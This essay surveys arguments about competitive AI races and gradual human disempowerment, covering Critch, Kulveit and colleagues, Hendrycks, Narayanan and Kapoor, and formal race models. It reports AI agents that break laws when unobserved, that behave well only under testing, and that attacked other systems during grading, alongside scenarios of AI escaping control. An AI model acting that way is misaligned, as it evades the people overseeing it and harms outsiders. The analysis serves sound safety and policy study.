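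Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one variation, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter countries relax theirs. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is at the front. He calls the process "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on which company or system takes each step. Fixing or closing one company would not stop it. People would have to give all the systems involved a strong aversion to pushing humans aside, or reduce the competitive pressure, and Critch thinks both are probably necessary.

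The story doesn't explain why an AI that does what its company's owners want would let the drinking water run out, since the owners want to go on living. One possible explanation is that the owners give up control. A board might begin by meeting its AI chief executive every week to check that it still agrees with the plan. These meetings slow the company down, so the board holds them less often, and so do its rivals' boards. The companies are again in a prisoner's dilemma, this time over whether to give up oversight.

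The strength of the pressure depends on how much a given expense or delay slows a company's growth. If a company spends money on people's needs and so grows one percentage point a year more slowly than an otherwise equal rival, the rival will take about 70 years to become twice as large. But if waiting for human approval slows the company's growth by 10 percentage points a quarter, the rival will be twice as large in less than two years. If these invented numbers are anything like the real ones, competition threatens human control much sooner than it threatens human living standards. For Critch's ending to happen, unsupervised companies must also drift so far from their owners' wishes that they stop spending even the small amount needed to keep people alive.

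### When institutions stop needing people

A later paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), extends the argument from companies to economies, cultures and governments. It argues that these institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible but more important reason, it argues, is that none of them could run without human work and thought. We have never seen what happens when such institutions can run without people.

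In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their work. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages and businesses have less reason to make what they want. Early prosperity would be weak evidence that this won't happen, because in the paper's simple model wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. People might still live comfortably for a long time on shares or government payments while their influence over economic decisions shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

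Culture has depended on people in a different way, because beliefs and customs need human minds to carry them. An ideology that destroys its followers therefore tends to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Newspapers and social media spread its conversations, which then became training data for other models. Users later found that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, but its behaviour had spread partly through machines.

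Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. This need is arguably a large part of why governments built schools and extended political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often answer to them less. A government that taxed AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also have AI police and soldiers, which would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but voters would have little leverage over a government that ignored the results.

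Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these institutions to correct another's failures could make matters worse. If people lose their wages, for example, the natural remedy is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government just as it was ceasing to depend on them. If AI-made media manipulates people, the government could regulate it, but that would give officials great power over what people read and believe. Giving voters more power over the government would help only if nobody was manipulating the voters. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI could spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising that make each of these remedies harder to adopt.

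People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did what its user asked, so safety work on individual systems would not be enough. The loss would also be locked in, because people would need votes, strikes and spending to reverse it, and those are the kinds of influence they would have lost.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, requiring that humans make critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind others. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the gradual loss of human control. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. The estimate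 is his personal judgement and isn't derived from a model or data set.

Oil states are the paper's best historical evidence, but they support a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. This suggests that a government can stay answerable to its people even when it needs them less, if its institutions are strong before the money arrives. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians as officials, police and soldiers, and most Norwegians still had jobs.

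### Is this evolution or breeding?

One objection to the selection argument is that people choose which AI systems to copy. Wolves became dogs because people kept and bred the tamer animals, not through free competition in the wild, and developers can likewise keep the safer models.

Hendrycks replies that the people who choose AI systems are competing too. He gives the example of a commander who believes that autonomous weapons carry a 10% risk of escaping control, but that fighting without them against an enemy who has them means certain defeat. The commander is free to refuse the weapons but will probably accept them. Similarly, when a company picks the model that will keep it in business, its choice mostly reflects the market. Hendrycks therefore sees little difference between breeding and natural selection in AI development, and thinks nearly all commercial AI development already works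 by natural selection.

That goes too far, because the outcome depends on what the market rewards. A business that uses an agent willing to break the law may pay fines and lose customers, so caution could be an advantage. Hendrycks accepts that such incentives exist but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them. His evidence is the history of AI, in which developers abandoned programs whose rules they could read for neural networks that worked better but that nobody fully understood. This shows that developers will accept less transparency to get better performance, but not that buyers prefer a system that cheats on their behalf, since such a system might also cheat them.

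Buyers and regulators could also change which variant has the advantage. In the worked example, the less cautious variant stops gaining if they remove one in eleven of its copies each quarter, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. If it spreads 50% faster, they would have to remove one in three. They would also have to keep doing this every quarter, because removing half of the less cautious copies once would delay the halfway point by only about seven quarters.

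Aviation shows that steady pressure of this kind can work. In the United States, a regulator must approve every new aircraft design before it enters service, and deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years. Hendrycks wants similar rules for AI. But a plane crash is hard to hide, and regulators learn from each one. Volkswagen may be a closer comparison. It installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. If inspectors see only how AI systems behave in tests, they will fail to remove the ones that misbehave only elsewhere. Selection for safety is therefore limited by how well people can detect unsafe behavior.

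Only three companies build the most capable models, so selection among AI systems is now somewhat closer to breeding, in which people choose the traits, than it would be in the market Hendrycks imagined. A regulator could watch three companies much more easily than thousands. Open-weight models are the main obstacle to this kind of control, because anyone can remove a model's caution with further training and no developer can recall the copies.

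### Would people let it happen?

Another criticism is that the people in these stories do very little. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences examines two accounts of gradual catastrophe, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička objects that their feedback loops run only one way, with each loss of influence leading to another and hardly anything counteracting the trend.

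He names several social mechanisms that could do so, including collective action. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the Luddites did. It may not matter whether AI really caused a given round of layoffs, because people act on what they believe caused it. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try hard to get it back.

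Countries will differ too. The European Union regulates markets heavily and has strong protection for workers, while the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy. Jedlička therefore doubts that every society would follow the same path to what Kulveit and colleagues call a "global and permanent" loss of influence. He expects branching paths, some of which may include a sudden break that he calls a social singularity, in which people might respond so strongly to the prospect of very powerful AI that they change how it develops, or prevent it, before it arrives.

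His criticism also applies to attempts to quantify the process, because a simulation can easily leave out the resistance he describes. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) leaves it out, and in its simulation safeguards delay the loss of human capacity by about a decade but never prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance works only while people have something to withhold. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a revolt succeeds when soldiers refuse to put it down. AI would weaken both forms of resistance. The Luddites had more to withhold than anyone would in a fully automated economy, yet Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also acknowledges that governments may suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that some paths may end in the disempowerment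 that the gradual accounts describe.

His point about national differences has a similar problem. A country that protects human jobs and human decisions may become poorer and weaker than its neighbours, and may then have to choose between copying them and depending on them. Whether this happens depends on how much the protection costs. If it slows growth by 1% a year, a country could keep it up for decades.

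Much therefore depends on timing. If people push back while companies and governments still need them, they have a good chance of changing the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues also believe that intervention is still possible, and they propose several measures. Their argument describes what happens if competition continues unchecked. Jedlička describes mechanisms that might check it, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to succeed.

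### The November 2026 dispute

On 25 November 2026, the people who build AI began to quarrel publicly over how much to hand over to it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The report for Axios said that some people at Anthropic think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that people make now. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

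Dario Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to a follow-up by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026).

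Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but he distinguished this from letting it carry out particular tasks. His examples in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thinks giving AI more independence in such work is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives.

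The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the argument about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence by delegating one useful task at a time, as Amodei supports, without anyone voting to let AI govern. Such delegation is already extensive at Anthropic, even though Amodei, its chief executive, opposes a handover. The Straits Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote over 90% of the company's code in September and is speeding up the development of the next model.

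The quarrel also offers some support for Jedlička. Executives who compete to build more autonomous AI were also competing in public to appear as defenders of human control, presumably because they think the public wants it. But they give up little by saying so. Amodei went further and said that it may make sense to limit recursive self-improvement, and to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs. Limiting recursive self-improvement would restrict work that Anthropic already relies on.

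## The view that AI outcomes stay open to correction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have time to correct mistakes with AI. Amodei, Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues all fear that people could lose control first, though they disagree about how. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades too, though this is their median outcome, not a certainty.

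On this view, there is no point at which a competitor wins the AI race. A follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), argues that no level of capability would bring sudden effects. If a company announced that it had built artificial general intelligence, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently the next day.

The position has since changed a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still hold that how fast AI has its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

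### From a capable model to everyday use

The argument begins with the difference between what a model can do and what people use it for. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but preparing a legal filing takes judgement that the exam doesn't measure. Someone also has to build a product around the model, and the people who buy it have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

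AI use spreads especially slowly where errors can cause harm. The program AlphaZero could master chess within hours by playing against itself because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round safe. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so AI may have to learn a job separately in each one.

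If AI spreads slowly, people have time to find and fix its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that ignores traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

How much this protects people depends on how fast use grows compared with how fast developers can fix a fault. Suppose a system with a hidden fault starts with 1% of a market, and its developer needs six months to find and fix the fault.

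| Use doubles every | Share of the market exposed after six months |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4% |
| 3 months | 4% |
| 1 month | 64% |

These numbers are invented, and researchers disagree about how fast people are adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a finding that 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. They object that a computer cost far more than trying a chatbot, and that the comparison ignored hours of use.

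Personal agents, which carry out tasks for one user, such as booking travel, may spread faster than tools that require a whole organisation to change. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

An agent connected to someone's email and bank account can do damage even if its owner rarely uses it, so hours of use are not the only thing that matters. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it adequately without alignment.

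Even if AI spread slowly, people might still be unable to reverse a bad choice. Britain's railways grew over decades and still kept their narrow gauge. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, because effects that start gradually may not stay gradual.

### When AI companies are the first users

An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals, banks or law firms to adopt it. Its staff are experts, and they can try out most software changes without endangering anyone. If AI speeds up AI research, it won't face many of the obstacles there that slow its spread elsewhere.

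There is already some evidence that AI progress has sped up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, which would mean that Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic, which commissioned METR's report, removed the most useful evidence from the public version.

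In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that recursive self-improvement might bring "unbounded speedups in methods", though they thought a gradual increase in automation more likely than a sudden break. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues say they take the possibility seriously and want to measure progress towards it. They also grant that AI has improved rapidly on research tasks whose results are easy to check. But they deny that AI agents can yet carry out open-ended research, or that automating research would by itself transform society quickly.

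Their evidence on open-ended research comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using AI models and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

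The agents did all the engineering without help. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven people who answered a survey about the test had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers found serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying a new approach, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

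The test is good evidence against inferring research ability from coding scores, but it covers only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and developers have since released better models. It also doesn't show how much AI can speed up research while people still choose the questions. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, takes a middle position. He considers self-improvement real and expects rapid progress, but doesn't think self-improvement will run away.

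Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic reply is that most risks come from deploying AI, so the speed of development matters less. That argument works for a medical system, which harms no patients until a hospital uses it, but less well for agents that can reach the internet. In the Hugging Face incident that worried Amodei, a program was still grading the agents when they attacked other systems, and no customer had to adopt them first.

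### Who pays for unsafe AI

Commercial incentives are a second reason to expect correction. A business that buys an unreliable AI system bears the cost of its errors, so buyers have reason to test a system before buying it, pay less for an unreliable one or choose another. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that poorly controlled AI will usually be "too error prone to make business sense".

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out when market incentives lead companies to make safe products. Companies must know how safe their products are, and customers must be able to find out and must prefer the safer ones. Unsafe products then sell for less and damage their makers' reputations, and lawsuits and regulation add to the cost. If people outside the sale can also make a company pay for harm done to them, the company has an incentive to do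 roughly the right amount of safety work. The paper uses this to explain why drug companies, which, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, don't all skimp on testing.

AI meets these conditions only in part. Customers, the companies that build neural networks, and the officials who might regulate them all find it hard to judge whether the networks are safe. The harm may also fall on people other than the customer. A court that buys a biased tool for predicting reoffending suffers less from its mistakes than the defendants do. Strict rules may also drive companies abroad, as in Critch's story. If one company's capabilities suddenly leapt ahead, it might gain so much that customers' opinions and the threat of lawsuits no longer mattered.

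Business customers therefore reward some kinds of safety much more than others. They have strong reason to reject an agent that pays the wrong supplier. Hendrycks's agent, which breaks the law only when nobody will notice, benefits its owner and harms outsiders, so customers have less reason to reject it.

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety helping companies compete. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies, counting Tesla, make a small sample, and Cruise lost its licence because of a regulator's decision, not market pressure. A crash is also easy to trace to a particular car. Social media companies faced much weaker pressure to be safe, because researchers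 still dispute what harm their recommendation algorithms do. Competition from TikTok also pushed them to rely on those algorithms more.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe how American steamboat operators, meatpackers and garment makers neglected safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They want similar rules for each industry that uses AI, rather than relying on markets alone. They expect governments to have an incentive to make such rules, since accidents mostly harm people nearby. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. But they exclude military AI from this analysis, and military advantage is much of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear losing.

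Even in a race with no finish line, companies would be under pressure to hurry. Askell and colleagues note that they would still gain from speed, especially when the gap between them is small. This doesn't establish how companies have actually responded to that pressure.

### Resilience instead of restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, so they focus mainly on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. They prefer it to nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models.

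Criminals use phishing emails to trick people into giving up their passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so limits on the model will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message or which model they used. The equivalent in biology would be screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

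Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restraint gets harder to enforce over time. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. The methods for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models follow the best proprietary ones within months. A government trying to stop capabilities from spreading would have to control more and more of what people may publish and build. If everyone relied on those controls alone, a leak or a cheaper way to train models could leave society unprepared. People who favour export controls would answer that AI needs advanced chips, which can be restricted as enriched uranium is. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls a modest measure, but think they would delay the spread of capabilities by months at most.

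They also concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The argument from slow adoption therefore doesn't apply to misuse, where the outcome depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly hopeful about computer security, because automated tools have long found software flaws faster than people can, and defenders can run these tools on systems they know from the inside. But they expect hospitals, schools and power grids to be at real risk, and accept that restricting access to the most advanced models might help for a short time.

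Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have neglected resilience because it requires so many people to act. A president can restrict a few companies by order, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies. RAND argues that governments also have a competitive reason to invest in resilience, because as AI accidents and misuse become more common, a country that manages them well will keep more of AI's benefits.

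Some of the programme's measures, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory accident reports, would help whichever side is right. Releasing open models is different because, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and staying ready to change course, but developers cannot recall open models, so this part of the plan is hard to correct.

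Irreversible harm is the most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting to see how a product fails is dangerous when the first failure may be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on trials in lower-stakes settings, and they regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that better AI will also help to detect. Such trials protect people only if a system behaves the same way when the stakes are higher.

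### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It would count against their view if AI clearly outperformed trained people at either task, if agents passed the test that Kirgis and colleagues set, or if medicine, law or finance adopted AI rapidly, before regulators could respond.

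It is harder to say what evidence would count against people who expect an early, lasting outcome, partly because they fear different things. Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI's effect on jobs has been slow so far, citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising wages even in some occupations that seemed exposed to AI. Several more years like that, with much more capable models, would weaken the case that competition forces companies to replace people quickly. They would be little evidence about Amodei's swarm, which could do its damage while employment was still high. Better evidence about that fear would be whether AI companies keep speeding up their own research while outside evaluators find serious faults, and whether the companies fix those faults before giving the next model more freedom.

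## Does competition lower safety? What the formal models say

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt reduce the race to two developers with two choices each. Real developers can vary how much care they take, some are stronger than others, and each knows something about its rivals' progress. Several formal models add these features. They use assumed numbers, so they can't measure how dangerous the actual AI race is, but they can show which assumptions make competition dangerous and which results disappear when an assumption changes.

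### A race for one prize

Most later models build on one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report that a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and four quantities describe the race:

- Capability (*x*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
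- Safety (*s*) is how much care a team takes, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Each team chooses its own level.
- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds losing to a rival, from 0 to 1.
- The number of teams is *n*.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, the team's safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

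The capability range μ determines how much a team can make up for a lack of skill by skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 1.5, that point is two thirds of the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If μ is 10, it is only a tenth of the gap, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. It now wins some races it would have lost, and each of these is worth *es* more to it, the difference between the value of its own success, *s*, and a rival's, (1 − *e*)*s*. But in the races it would have won anyway, the probability that its AI causes a disaster rises by ε. At a Nash equilibrium this gain and loss are equal, and their size depends on what the teams know.

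If no team knows any capability, even its own, they all choose the same safety and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Lowering safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, so the gain is *es* × ε/μ and the loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 1.5, both teams choose a safety of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

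If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a strong team takes more care, because it will probably win and so has more to lose from a cut in safety. Suppose the same two teams each set safety at a fraction *a* of their capability *x*. A team's score is then (1 − *a*)*x*, and lowering its safety by ε lets it overtake any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *a*) higher. That adds ε/((1 − *a*)μ) to its chance of winning, and each extra win is worth *ax*. The loss is ε times its existing chance of winning, *x*/μ. Setting gain and loss equal gives *a*/(1 − *a*) = 1, so *a* is one half. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 1.0, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk has doubled to 50%. For *n* teams and any enmity *e*, the fraction is 1/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), and safety still cannot go above 1.

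If everyone knows every capability, only the best team's lead over the second, Δ, matters. To beat a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team stops chasing when *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, when *s* is at most Δ/*e*. So the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. In the example, the lead averages 0.5, but a few leads are larger than 1 and the excess adds no safety, so the leader's safety averages slightly less than 0.5 and the risk is about 52%.

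With five teams, the risk is higher in all three cases. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it bears less of the danger it adds, and safety falls to 0.3. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at a fifth of that capability, which averages 0.25 for the winner. If every team knows every capability, the best team sets its safety level equal to its lead, which also averages only 0.25.

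| Teams, enmity and capability range | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, range 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, range 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, range 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, range 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, range 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

### Why more knowledge can raise the risk

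Surprisingly, the teams would be safest knowing nothing, because a team that doesn't know its own strength has an average chance of winning, and so an average amount to lose by being careless. Once it learns that it is weak, it has little to lose and takes more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory study of this kind of pressure.

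Learning the rival's capability as well can help or hurt, as three pairs of teams from the first row of the table show.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 0.3 | 30% | 0% |
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 75% | 60% |

A leader that can see its rivals' capabilities can be careful when they are far behind, but it gives up most of its safety when one is close. The danger under full knowledge therefore comes from close races, while under private knowledge it comes from weak teams winning. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. With n teams, the probability of this falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as the capability range μ grows, while the probability of a close race falls only in proportion to 1/μ. At a range of 4, full knowledge is therefore almost three times as dangerous as private knowledge.

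The order of these two cases can reverse if the teams mind losing less. When enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader with full knowledge can double its safety, because a rival that minds losing less won't take large risks to catch up. In the private case, the same change raises safety by only a third. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, full knowledge is safer when the capability range is below about 1.67.

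Luck can reverse the order too. In the original model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead sets the odds of winning at *e*^(*m* × lead), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms, the lead is the difference in scores and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time if *m* is 6, and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 50. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, full knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. Below that, close rivals have less to gain from a little more speed, so they sacrifice less safety for it.

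Under both changes, teams are still never worse off knowing nothing about themselves than knowing only their own capability. But nobody can arrange that ignorance any more. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers run their models on the same public benchmarks and can see that their rivals are a few months away. In the model, the leader has the least reason to be careful when teams have full knowledge and the lead is small, which is close to the current situation.

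The model deals with knowledge of capability. Its teams never observe one another's safety, and that is the knowledge that helps in a stag hunt. So the model isn't an argument against Amodei's proposal to open AI companies to outside evaluators.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a real race, the losers run dangerous experiments as well. Suppose there are two teams, and their precautions count equally towards the overall risk. With an enmity of 1, a range of 1.5, no luck and no knowledge of capabilities, the paper's formula gives a safety of 0.375 instead of 0.75, so the risk rises from 25% to 62.5%. Safety falls because each team gets only half the benefit of its own precautions but loses just as much speed by taking them.

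The historical evidence for the model is thinner. In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force, believing itself far behind, hurried to catch up. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. That fits the prediction that a developer that thinks it is behind, and can't check, will take more risk. But this case and three others were chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't also test it.

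### When developers copy whoever is ahead

The teams in these models each calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models developers who copy whoever is doing well, much as Hendrycks expects companies to copy one another's AI agents. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which the more successful a strategy is, the more it spreads through a population.

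Two developers at a time race over many rounds. Each round brings some income from the market, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost every round. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves *f* times as fast, but it runs a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. There is also some chance in each round that its conduct comes to light and it earns nothing that round. Developers follow one of three strategies:

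- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which means starting out safe and then doing whatever the rival did in the round before.

From time to time, a developer compares its average earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly earnings guide imitation. At β = 0.1, the paper's usual value, a developer has a 73% chance of copying a rival who earns 10 units more and a 27% chance of copying one who earns 10 units less. Occasionally, a developer tries a new strategy at random. The model's output is the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

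If the race is short and the prize is large, the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe developers each earn half the prize, and we set their average earnings per round to 1. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so each averages *f*(1 − *p*) per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and averages 2*f*(1 − *p*), while the safe one gets almost nothing.

All developers do better if everyone is safe when *f*(1 − *p*) is below 1, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*f*. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. Over one meeting with each kind, a safe developer earns 1 + 0 and an unsafe one earns 2*f*(1 − *p*) + *f*(1 − *p*), or 3*f*(1 − *p*). Safety therefore spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*f*). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them,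 unsafe development spreads even though everyone would earn more if all developers were safe.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Carelessness spreads and developers gain |
| 60% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Carelessness spreads and developers lose |
| 70% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Carelessness spreads and developers lose |
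| 90% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Safety spreads |

At a 60% risk, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, they are in a stag hunt, because a developer whose rival is safe earns 1 by staying safe and only 0.9 by being careless. Carelessness still spreads at 70%, because careless developers earn more on average in a population that contains both types.

Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because by the time the developer retaliates, its rival is ahead and takes the prize. In a long race, where income from each round matters more than a distant prize, retaliation hurts the careless developer badly, and the two cautious strategies take over when the risk is 60%. Han and colleagues also find long races in which developers are more careful than is good for them as a group. A regulator should therefore focus mainly on limiting speed in a short race and on detecting unsafe conduct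 in a long one.

The lower threshold doesn't mean that society should accept a 30% risk of catastrophe in return for faster AI. In the basic model, a setback ruins only the careless developer, and the model measures welfare by developers' average earnings. The short-race thresholds stay the same if all developers share the damage, but the model still leaves out people outside the race. If it counted their losses, safety would be the better outcome for everyone at much lower risks, and carelessness would spread against the common interest over a wider range of risks.

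### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Developers might hurry because they want profits soon, because others would bear part of the harm from a disaster, or because they want to beat their rivals. Each cause calls for a different remedy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each cause contributes.

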